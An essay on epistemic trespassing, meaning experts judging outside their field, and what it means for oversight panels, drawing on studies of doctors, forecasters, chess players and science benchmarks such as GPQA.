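# Experts Judging Outside Their Field: A Hazard for Expert Oversight Panels

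## What it means for an expert to judge outside their field

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another field where they lack competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne introduced the term in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), though the practice is far older. It matters for oversight because governments, research funders and AI developers convene expert panels to answer questions that draw on several fields, and a member who is highly competent on one part of a question may be close to a novice on the rest.

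The standard case of an expert judging outside their field is the chemist Linus Pauling. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the 1962 Nobel Peace Prize, and the National Library of Medicine lists him as the only person with two unshared Nobels. From 1973 until his death in 1994, he worked on nutrition and disease, particularly vitamin C. He urged people to take many times the accepted daily requirement, claiming that these doses prevented and eased the common cold and could treat cancer. When trials contradicted his claims, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

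Researchers ran more than two dozen trials after Pauling made his claim about colds. Cochrane's *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold* pooled placebo-controlled trials and found that people in the general population who took the vitamin regularly caught colds about as often as people on placebo (a risk ratio of 0.97, where 1 means no difference, across 10,708 participants). Their colds were a little shorter, by 8% in adults. So Pauling was wrong about prevention for most people and slightly right about duration.

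In support of the cancer claim, Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported longer survival in two series of patients, but they worked backwards from records, without blinding or random assignment. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no significant difference between vitamin C and placebo. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* describes the public dispute that followed, in which both sides traded accusations of misconduct and incompetence. Later work on how the body absorbs the vitamin showed that both sides had overlooked the importance of how it was given. As Nauman, Gray and colleagues recount in *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* (2018), Cameron's patients had received it by vein as well as by mouth and the Mayo patients only by mouth, and the same 1.25 g dose gives a peak blood concentration 6.6 times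 higher by vein. This doesn't vindicate Pauling, because the 23 intravenous trials in their review had a median of 17 patients, and only one of them randomised patients between vitamin C and standard care. But it does suggest that whether a claim turns out to be true is a poor test of whether the expert who made it was trespassing. Pauling's fault was to be sure of a clinical answer that his evidence could not support.

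### Fields, experts and hybridized questions

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, along with the evidence and skills needed to answer them. A field can be much narrower than an academic discipline, and its boundaries are blurry. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for example, share some questions but bring different resources to them. An expert has both enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. People who meet this threshold can still differ in the depth of their expertise. Expertise is also relative to a time, so Isaac Newton was an expert in the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken.

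That definition doesn't mention degrees, posts or reputation, though other accounts do. *Pseudoexpertise* (Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues, 2021) surveys definitions based on superior knowledge, on the service an expert performs for laypeople, and on whether a reasonably large group of people regards someone as an expert. Competence is what matters for a panel, since a title does not itself make a correct answer more likely, but a convener can mostly see only titles. A credential is often a good sign of expertise, but it tends to cover a whole discipline, while the panel's question belongs to a much narrower field.

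A hybridized question is one whose answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne's example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on. A question can become hybridized without any change in its wording. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers tried to answer "Are we free?" by conceptual analysis. Neuroscientists and psychologists then produced relevant evidence, and training in metaphysics was no longer enough to answer the question. Policy questions are usually hybridized from the start. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve but will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs.

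An outsider can fall short on such a question by lacking the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. In the lockdown example, a virologist who has never read the economics of school closures and could not assess a study of them lacks both. A labour economist may have the statistical skill to interpret hospital data but never have seen any. A virologist whose briefing pack contains ten economics papers has the evidence but can't tell the sound papers from the weak ones. Conveners are quite likely to create this last situation, because a secretariat can circulate papers in an afternoon but has no comparably quick way to teach panel members to assess them.

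Ballantyne argues that people should be less confident in these cases because of what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how someone arrived at a belief rather than about whether the belief is true. An expert who recognises that a question is hybridized, and that they are a novice in one of the fields, learns that they reached their answer in an unreliable way. That is a reason to be less sure of the answer, even though it doesn't support a different one.

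A natural reply is that one good method can be enough. A mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault need not also run a test that takes several hours. Ballantyne agrees about the mechanic but denies that the trespasser is in the same position, because granting that a question is hybridized gives the trespasser a reason to doubt that their own field's resources are enough. This argument works only if a reliable answer requires the other field's evidence. If that evidence is merely relevant, the home field's resources may still be enough, and panel members can reasonably disagree about which case they face. Ballantyne also considers several defences, such as the claim that a trespasser's skills carry over, and thinks they seldom succeed.

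Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question in another field, which can be appropriate, from holding a confident opinion about it. When scientists announced that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele did the demanding work of learning enough of the science to see how it bore on the debate, and became competent in both fields. On a panel, a toxicologist who asks the economist how a cost estimate was built is investigating. But a chair who requires every member to score every criterion turns the toxicologist into a trespasser, because the toxicologist must then put a number on the cost estimate.

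### What trespassing is not

Writers differ on how widely to apply the word "trespassing". Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, apply it to anyone who lacks expertise in a domain and expresses an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence, and Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, also include untrained novices. The narrower sense, which covers only people with real expertise in some field, suits panels better because every panelist has some. It also distinguishes trespassing from plain ignorance. Pauling's two Nobel Prizes probably helped him persuade more people about vitamin C than a layperson with the same mistaken views could have. DiPaolo (2022) asks that any account of what is wrong with trespassing include the trespasser's expertise in the explanation, and that it also cover trespassers who don't acknowledge what they are doing. The second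 requirement matters because people who lack competence in a subject often don't realize it, a pattern that psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect.

Fraud is a different problem from judging outside one's field. For about thirty years the French media treated Stéphane Bourgoin as a leading authority on serial killers. He had invented his FBI training, his interviews with 77 killers and the murdered wife who had supposedly led him to the subject. Fuhrer and colleagues use his case to introduce the pseudoexpert, someone who seeks an expert's standing but is unable or unwilling to do what an expert does for the public. A background check would have exposed Bourgoin but found nothing wrong with Pauling, whose qualifications were all genuine.

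Conflict of interest is a separate problem, but the usual remedy, excluding people who might profit, can leave a panel judging outside its field. Appavoo (2022), in *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, describes the Canadian panels behind the breast-screening guidelines of 2011 and 2018. Nephrologists, who are kidney specialists, chaired both. Neither panel included a radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist, apparently because such specialists might profit from more screening. Appavoo argues that panels without these specialists kept relying on an old Canadian trial with a visible defect. Of the 24 late-stage cancers in that trial, 19 were in the mammography group and 5 in the comparison group, an imbalance that chance would produce about 3 times in 1,000.

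Appavoo is a radiologist and so has a side in this dispute. The absence of radiologists also may not explain the lapse, because a lopsided split between trial groups is a statistical problem that specialists in reviewing evidence should catch. Radiologists could more plausibly have added knowledge of how the trial sites enrolled women, which is where the trouble began, according to later eyewitnesses.

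Ordinary disagreement between qualified people is not trespassing either. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* gives a new virus or a new vaccine technology as cases where experts differ, or are unsure, without any failure on their part. A convener will probably find this the hardest thing to tell apart from trespassing, because both produce a split vote. It helps to find out exactly what the experts disagree about. Two epidemiologists who differ over a transmission rate are disagreeing inside their field, but if an epidemiologist and an economist differ over what a school closure costs, one of them is probably judging outside their own.

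### Calibration, resolution and overconfidence

The harm done by an expert who judges outside their field depends on how often they are right and how confident they are, and a panel can measure the two separately. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose member A answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets six right. A well-calibrated member with the same confidence would get about nine right, so A's confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because if each answer had a 90% chance of being right and the questions were independent, a score of six or fewer would happen only about once in 80 such sets.

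Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Member A has no resolution because A said 90% every time. Member B also gets six out of ten, but says 80% for five answers, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right. B is perfectly calibrated and has some resolution, so a chair can tell which of B's answers are more likely to be right. Member C says 60% every time and gets six right. C is also perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so C's confidence doesn't help the chair pick out the good answers.

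The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. When six out of ten answers are right, the score equals 0.24 plus a penalty for poor calibration minus a credit for resolution.

| Member | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration penalty | Resolution credit | Brier score |
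|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| C | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

All three members know the same amount, measured crudely by the number of right answers, but A is still the worst to have on a panel. Experts are usually less accurate outside their field. If their confidence drops too, the panel can discount what they say. The problem arises when they are less accurate but just as confident.

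*Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review across disciplines, distinguishes several kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one's answers are correct more often than they are, as A does. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to one's peers, as A would by expecting to come top of the panel and finishing in the middle. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow. A would show it by giving ranges for ten quantities, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, if only six of them did.

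In the review, experts gave ranges that were too narrow however researchers defined "expert", but so does nearly everyone. People who counted as experts by experience or job title typically overestimated their own performance, while results were mixed for those who had shown their knowledge on a test. The few studies of overplacement suggest that experts tend to underrate themselves relative to others. A convener who picks panel members by title and years of service, as most probably do, is therefore using the two criteria associated with overestimation.

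### Three settings where the problem arises

The most familiar setting is the advisory or evaluation panel, such as a guideline committee, a group of scientific advisers in an emergency, or the reviewers who score grant applications. The questions these panels face are usually hybridized because they start from practical decisions, which draw on more than one field. Whether clinics should screen women in their forties for breast cancer depends on what a mammogram can detect, what the trials show, what the programme costs, and how women weigh a false alarm against an early diagnosis. A radiologist is an expert on the first of these and perhaps on none of the others.

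In expert red-teaming, specialists deliberately probe an AI system for harmful or failing behaviour in their subject. A microbiologist might ask a model for help with a dangerous experiment and then judge whether the reply would really assist someone. This means judging whether the science is right, whether a person with less training could act on it, and whether the reply adds something to what a library already offers. The microbiologist also has to judge whether a differently worded request would have drawn out more help. That requires knowledge of language models, a subject in which a microbiologist may be a complete novice.

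The word "expert" often hides all this. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications that were about building machine-learning systems and referred to experts or non-experts. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert, and for 29 the reviewers could not even infer a criterion. When there was one, it was mostly a job, a degree or certificate, or time spent in the work. One study's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The sample goes back to the 1990s and covers system-building in general, so it is weak evidence of how today's red teams recruit. Still, a reader who learns only that "experts" checked a system's output can't tell what their field was or whether the questions stayed within it.

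In AI-assisted review, the newest of the three settings, an AI tool drafts, checks or scores part of a judgement about research or about another system's output. A reviewer who is weak in statistics might ask the tool to check a paper's analysis, which could supply some of the evidence and skill the reviewer lacks. But the reviewer then also has to judge how reliable the tool is on that type of analysis, which is another field of expertise. Reviewers also have the most reason to ask for this help on the parts of a paper where they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

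## How accurate experts are outside their field

Experts judging outside their field usually do worse than specialists, but how much worse depends heavily on the task. Doctors treating patients outside their specialty do moderately worse. Political forecasters outside their specialty do almost as well as specialists, mainly because the specialists aren't very accurate themselves. On hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, people with doctoral training in another science do only a little better than guessing.

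How accurate experts seem outside their field also depends on the comparison group. An expert who looks poor beside a specialist may look excellent beside a layperson, and either can be a convener's realistic alternative.

### Doctors outside their specialty

Hospitals provide the best evidence from real work, because specialists there often treat patients whose conditions fall outside their specialty. Weingarten and colleagues' *Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care* (2002) examined 5,112 admissions to six hospitals around Cleveland, Ohio, for pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure or bleeding from the upper gut. It compared general internists, subspecialists treating a condition within their subspecialty (such as a cardiologist treating heart failure) and subspecialists treating one outside it (such as a cardiologist treating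 pneumonia). The last group treated a quarter of the patients.

After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the researchers found that patients with three of the four conditions stayed longer under these out-of-field doctors. The table gives the extra length of stay, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Extra stay compared with subspecialists inside their field | Extra stay compared with general internists |
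|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23% (15 to 32) | 16% (8 to 26) |
| Upper gut bleeding | 22% (7 to 39) | 15% (2 to 30) |
| Pneumonia | 14% (5 to 24) | 18% (9 to 28) |

Patients of out-of-field subspecialists were also more likely to die in hospital than patients of in-field subspecialists, with an odds ratio of 1.46. At that ratio, if 5% of patients died under in-field doctors, about 7% would die under out-of-field doctors. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on length of stay.

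The comparison with general internists counts against picking a panel by eminence. Subspecialists have usually trained for longer, yet the internists' patients went home sooner. Broad experience of common illnesses apparently prepared doctors better for treating pneumonia than deep knowledge of the heart did.

However, nobody assigned these patients to doctors at random. A pneumonia patient may end up under a cardiologist because of an existing heart condition, and that patient would probably stay longer under any doctor. Adjusting for severity corrects for this only as far as the severity score captures such differences between patients. Length of stay is also an imperfect measure of good judgement, since a doctor may be right to keep a patient longer for one more test.

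A reorganisation at the University of Michigan allowed a somewhat cleaner comparison. In 2001 the hospital merged its rheumatology and nephrology services into general medicine (Today's Hospitalist, *A look at how specialty can affect physician performance in the inpatient setting*), putting subspecialists and general internists on the same wards. Parekh and colleagues (2004) then analysed 2,617 admissions under 40 doctors. Compared with general internists' patients, rheumatologists' patients stayed 0.56 days longer and cost $431 more to treat, while endocrinologists' patients stayed 0.38 days longer and cost $1,100 more. Deaths and readmissions didn't differ significantly, so the out-of-field doctors seem to have reached similar results more slowly and at greater expense.

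The study included only 40 doctors, so one rheumatologist who was unusually slow to discharge patients could shift the average for the whole specialty. Parekh and colleagues also found that patients stayed 0.35 days less when their doctor was in the top fifth for recent experience on general wards. A lack of recent practice may therefore explain part of the subspecialists' disadvantage. A convener can ask about recent practice, which a certificate doesn't show.

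In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), Hashem, Chi and Friedman gave four patient cases to each of 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine. They recorded each physician's reasoning and probability estimate for each diagnosis. The physicians tended to "pull" cases toward their own specialty. They thought of more possible diagnoses inside it than outside it, and they rated those diagnoses as more probable.

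This habit may be sensible in the setting where the specialist learned it. Suppose 60% of the breathless patients in a cardiologist's clinic have a heart problem, but only 25% of those on a general ward do. A test result that is twice as likely in heart patients as in others should raise the probability of a heart problem to 75% in the clinic and 40% on the ward. A cardiologist who assumes the clinic's 60% rate on the ward will say 75% when the right answer is 40%, despite reading the test correctly. A panel member could make the same mistake after a career spent on cases that other people had already selected as relevant to the member's field.

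Pull is especially harmful when a patient has two problems and only one belongs to the doctor's specialty. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) showed 74 Swiss physicians (general practitioners, psychiatrists and hospital residents) short videos of an actor playing patients with one or two diseases. Some of the patients with two diseases had one physical and one mental illness, such as diabetes and post-traumatic stress disorder. These cases are the medical equivalent of a hybridized question.

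The researchers used a measure called d′ to score how well each group could tell patients with two diseases from patients with one. A d′ of 0 means a doctor can't tell them apart at all, and higher values mean better detection. Overall, the physicians missed 71% of the two-disease patients and wrongly saw two diseases in 7% of the others, for a d′ of about 0.9. General practitioners and psychiatrists both did worse on cases that extended beyond their own field. The emergency department residents, who had broader recent practice, scored slightly above 1 on both physical and mental cases.

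The groups saw different sets of videos, so the residents may have done better partly because their cases were easier. The scoring was also generous, since a doctor who named two wrong diseases and was at least 95% sure of each still got credit for detecting that the patient had two diseases. The experiment therefore measured whether doctors noticed a second problem, not whether they identified it. This is still worrying for a panel, because a member who never notices the economic half of a question won't ask the economist about it.

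### Forecasters outside their specialty

Forecasting gives nearly the opposite result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Most questions were about whether something, such as a country's defence spending, would rise, fall or stay roughly the same. Participants made predictions about regions they specialised in and regions they didn't, and Tetlock called them "dilettantes" when they predicted outside their specialty. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the dilettantes were about as accurate as the specialists.

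Specialists and experts from other fields both easily beat undergraduates who worked from brief summaries, but both were less accurate than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent trend would continue. Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge soon stops improving political forecasts, and that an attentive newspaper reader may already have most of the benefit. Experts who explained most events by one big idea were especially inaccurate when they made long-range forecasts about their own specialty.

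*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a more recent contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought experts on several different dangers together with superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants spent four months trying to persuade each other, with little success. By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions because the answers were known.

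The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the contest, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* that superforecasters and subject-matter experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. As in Tetlock's work, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules, here predicting no change or extending the current trend.

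According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the tournament's organisers distinguished experts on the risk in question from experts on other risks and from people who study existential risk in general, so the tournament is close to a direct test of how well experts judge outside their field. The Institute's summary gives no separate score for the experts on other risks, but if they were one of the groups it compared, they trailed the best group by at most 0.18 standard deviations. With 38 questions, several about closely related AI benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest real difference.

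The results also differed widely between subjects, which the overall scores don't show. The first four rows below give the probability each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved, and the last two give each group's median forecast for 2024.

| Question | Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | Achieved | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Achieved | 25% | 7.2% |
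| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | Achieved | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | Achieved | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The domain experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups were nearly tied in overall accuracy, but they made different mistakes. The near-tie may partly reflect the domain experts' enthusiasm for their own technology, which happened to help on some questions and hurt on others.

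Specialists have forecast AI better than skilled generalists, but still not accurately. If the four AI questions are treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, the domain experts' probabilities give a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Benjamin Todd found the same order when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

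Predicting the results of experiments is a more controlled task, because the researchers know the right answers and every forecaster sees the same description. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the motivation they offered, such as small payments or donations to charity. About 550 workers took part in each condition. The researchers then showed 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the average number of points workers scored in 15 others.

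Behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists made about equally accurate forecasts, although the academics had expected field to matter. DellaVigna and Pope also compared each academic's forecasts on topics they had published on with the same academic's forecasts on other topics, which avoids any distortion from better forecasters choosing different specialties. Having written a paper on the topic made no detectable difference, and the data were precise enough to rule out even a 5% reduction in the typical error.

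The academics predicted how many points people would score more accurately than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Many of the online workers had a sensible idea of what would motivate people but made all their predictions too low. A layperson's ranking might therefore be as useful as a professor's when a panel only has to choose the best of several options. Professors have an advantage, whatever their subfield, when the panel has to estimate the size of an effect.

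There are good reasons not to generalize too far from this result. DellaVigna and Pope point out that the task was artificial, that forecasters spent only minutes on it, and that experts might do better where institutional detail matters, as in health insurance. In *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, Pope adds that he isn't suggesting anyone consult a neighbour instead of a doctor. The academics also all studied human decisions or incentives, so a behavioural economist forecasting a psychological experiment was still close to their own field.

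A German study, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026), used a question closer to policy. In it, 127 economics professors predicted what share of respondents in a survey experiment would support higher school spending. One group of respondents got no information, one learned what schools already spent per pupil, and one could click to find out. For these groups, the professors predicted support of 65%, 49% and 53%, while actual support was 77%, 59% and 72%. A representative sample of the public was further off on all three, predicting 47%, 41% and 40%.

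Education economists made nearly the same predictions as other economists. Grewenig and colleagues take this as a sign that the professors' advantage came from general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of education. That seems plausible, but only about 8% of the professors, roughly ten people, had published on education economics, which is too few to detect anything but a large benefit from specialising.

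The professors' advantage over the public also depended on what they were predicting. Telling people the spending figure cut support by 18 percentage points. The professors' forecasts implied a cut of 16 points, while the public's implied only 6. Offering people a link to look up the figure cut support by 5 points, and the public's forecasts implied a cut of 7 points, while the professors' implied 12. The professors predicted the level of support more accurately than the public in every group, but they overestimated the effect of the link, which most respondents never clicked.

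### Hard questions in the natural sciences

The largest measured losses in accuracy come from exam questions written to test AI systems. For *GPQA* (2023), David Rein and colleagues asked specialists to write difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working toward a PhD in the same subject then answered them, as did people with equivalent training in a different subject. These outsiders could search the web for as long as they liked but couldn't use AI assistants, and they typically spent more than half an hour on each question.

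The specialists got 65% of the questions right and the outsiders 34%. Blind guessing would give 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. The gap was widest in chemistry, where specialists scored 72% and outsiders 31%, and narrower in biology, where they scored 67% and 43%.

GPQA exaggerates how much accuracy experts typically lose outside their field, because Rein and colleagues paid question writers bonuses when specialists answered correctly and outsiders didn't. A random sample of questions from a chemist's working week would surely show a smaller gap between specialists and outsiders. But the test does show that on some questions, scientific training, motivation and an internet connection barely help outsiders. An oversight panel can't assume that its own questions are easier, especially when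 it has assembled because the answers aren't in a textbook.

Experts can struggle even with questions inside their field. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed, and many include an image. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their individual areas of expertise.

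That figure isn't comparable with the GPQA scores, because each question in the virology test came with several statements and people got credit only if they marked every one correctly. With five statements, guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, so 22% is well above chance. The questions were also deliberately hard and relied on knowledge that people gain in the lab and seldom write down. Everyone answered questions in their own specialty, so the test didn't directly measure accuracy outside it. The results do suggest that even "virologist who works on this family of viruses" can be too broad a description of the competence a question needs. For example, someone who has grown a virus in one type of cell may never have seen a problem that appears in another.

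### What carries over from one field to another

Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying knowledge or skill learned in one setting to another. Transfer is near when the settings are alike and far when they aren't. Researchers long disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all, partly because they meant different things by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to fix this in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) by separating the ways two settings can differ: the subject, the physical place, the time since learning, the purpose, the social setting and the form of the task, such as speaking instead of writing.

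By this scheme, an expert who joins a panel may be attempting far transfer without changing subject. An epidemiologist who normally spends weeks alone with a dataset now has to advise a minister aloud, in an afternoon, on what to do. If the question also involves economics, the subject changes too. Barnett and Ceci also distinguish between kinds of learning, which range from specific procedures to general principles. A toxicologist can't use an assay routine to judge a cost estimate, but can still apply the principle that results need a comparison group.

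Even when a principle applies, people often fail to notice. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak demonstrated this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and later experiments. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of people think of it unaided. Some students first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About 30% of them solved the tumour problem, and the share rose to about 75% when the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

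Most of the students who failed without the hint evidently knew what they needed to know but didn't connect it with the problem. They were novices who had read a story minutes before, so experts with years of practice may do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a panel member's claim that their general analytical skill will carry over. The member may have a skill that could help but never think to use it. A chair can help by asking, for example, whether anyone has seen a similar flaw in another kind of study.

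Expert skill carried over well in one study of historians. In *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), Sam Wineburg had eight historians and eight high-school students think aloud while reading documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolution. Some of the historians specialized in other places and periods, but they still checked who had written a document before reading it, compared accounts and distrusted the textbook. The students tended to trust the textbook most.

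In *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998), Wineburg compared two historians, one who knew Lincoln's period well and one who didn't, as they read documents about Lincoln's views on race. The second historian was confused at first and kept asking questions of the texts, but eventually pieced together an interpretation much like the specialist's. Two people are too few to show how often this happens, but the study suggests what helped. The second historian had the relevant documents, the time to work through them and a method that suited them. A virologist given a pack of economics papers has the documents and the time but lacks a suitable method.

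Experts can also perform worse when they leave their specialty but stay within their field. In *Specialization Effect and Its Influence on Memory and Problem Solving in Expert Chess Players* (2009), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested players who specialised in different openings. Although the rules, pieces and aims of chess are the same whatever the opening, players solving problems from their own opening performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in skill. Much of what looks like general skill in an expert is apparently memory for particular positions, so expertise in the right subfield can matter as much as a higher rank.

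Old knowledge can also make people perform worse than if they had never learned it, which psychologists call negative transfer. Abraham Luchins showed this in the 1940s with puzzles about measuring water. Given jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure 100 by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. People who had solved several puzzles this way kept using the method even when subtracting one jar from another would have been enough. Many of them got stuck when they had to measure 25 with jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the old method fails. The answer is 28 minus 3, which people without the earlier practice found easily.

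Luchins's volunteers had picked up their habit in minutes. Jennifer Wiley tested deeper knowledge in *Expertise as Mental Set* (1998), with puzzles that asked for one word to link three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan will think of "home plate". People who knew a lot about baseball solved fewer of these misleading puzzles than people who knew little. Hashem, Chi and Friedman saw something similar in their specialists. Diagnoses from their own field, which a layperson wouldn't have known, came to mind first and seemed more probable than they should have.

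### Which tasks punish leaving one's field

How much accuracy experts lose outside their field depends on how much specialist knowledge helps with the question. In politics, specialists' extra knowledge barely improved their forecasts, so experts on other regions could match them. The chemists in Rein's study knew the answers to many questions that physicists and biologists couldn't work out, so being outside the field could greatly reduce accuracy. Before worrying about who is outside their field, a convener should therefore ask whether specialists have a record of being right on this type of question.

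Where specialists do have an advantage, outsiders fall furthest short when that advantage rests on detailed knowledge they can't pick up quickly. Predicting whether a step in a virus-culture protocol would fail requires such knowledge, so a red-teaming panel that gives the question to a general microbiologist is probably taking a serious risk. The gap is smaller when the evidence fits in a briefing pack and the outsider already has the skill to interpret it, as Wineburg's second historian did.

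Many panel questions contain both types. In the Canadian breast-screening dispute, a statistician from outside medicine would have been well suited to spotting the lopsided trial groups but poorly suited to finding out how the trial sites had enrolled women.

Tasks are also dangerous when they look like the expert's usual work but aren't. The out-of-field doctors in Cleveland were on familiar wards, dealing with familiar tests and symptoms, and in such settings the pull toward one's own specialty can do harm. A cardiologist asked to judge a bridge design would probably see the need for help. The panel members most at risk are likely to be those from neighbouring fields, such as a clinical trialist judging a study in education or a biosecurity specialist judging how a language model would respond to a reworded request.

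The difference between tasks is probably smaller than the reported results make it look. No study has tested the same experts on forecasts, diagnoses and exam questions, and Rein and colleagues rewarded writers for questions that outsiders would fail, which Tetlock did not aim to do. A small loss of accuracy outside an expert's field also does not mean that the outsider's judgement is good. Tetlock's dilettantes matched the specialists, but both did worse than a rule that extended the latest trend. For forecasts of this kind, showing every panel member the trend line before they answer may help more than replacing an outsider with a specialist.

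## Whether experts notice that they have left their field

There is little direct evidence, but it suggests that experts become somewhat less confident outside their field. Researchers with PhDs rate their knowledge of other disciplines far below their knowledge of their own, and people asked to estimate a percentage as a range give wider ranges on a subject they know less well. But their ranges are much too narrow even on the subject they know best.

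Most research on this question tested people within a single subject rather than comparing the same people inside and outside their field. Many of the "experts" were members of the public who rated themselves as knowledgeable. These studies can suggest why a panel member might miss a gap in their knowledge, but they can't show how often credentialed experts miss one in someone else's field.

### The same people tested in two subjects

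The closest thing to a direct test is McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008). They gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group answered 20 questions on a subject it knew and 20 on the other group's subject. For each question, participants gave a low and a high figure, aiming to be 90% sure that the true figure lay between them. The table shows how often these ranges contained the true figure.

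| Type of question | Subject the group knew | Subject the other group knew |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, such as the share of students who were graduates | 44% | 41% |
| Quantities, such as the number of undergraduates | 43% | 36% |

The difference on percentage questions wasn't statistically significant, so people were about equally overconfident on both subjects. They knew less about the other group's subject, and the midpoints of their ranges were further from the truth, but they also gave wider ranges. Suppose someone's best guesses are typically off by 8 percentage points on a familiar subject and 16 on an unfamiliar one. If they also double the width of their ranges, their ranges will contain the truth equally often on both.

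On quantity questions, people who knew less about the subject didn't give wider ranges, so their ranges missed the correct answer more often. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the size of the IT figures, which averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university figures. They treat this result as an exception, but it may be the more relevant one for a panel that has to estimate costs in the billions.

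A second experiment asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. They expected people's ranges to contain the true answer about 75% of the time on a familiar subject and 48% of the time on an unfamiliar one. They were roughly right about the unfamiliar subject but far too optimistic about the familiar one. A panel chair with the same expectations would trust a specialist's range and discount an outsider's, although both would miss the true answer more than half the time. The specialist's range would still be more useful, because it would be narrower and closer to the truth.

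This is only a rough model of an expert panel. Being a student at a university is a weak sort of expertise, and estimating enrolment figures isn't a profession. The two subjects were also too different for anyone to confuse, unlike neighbouring fields.

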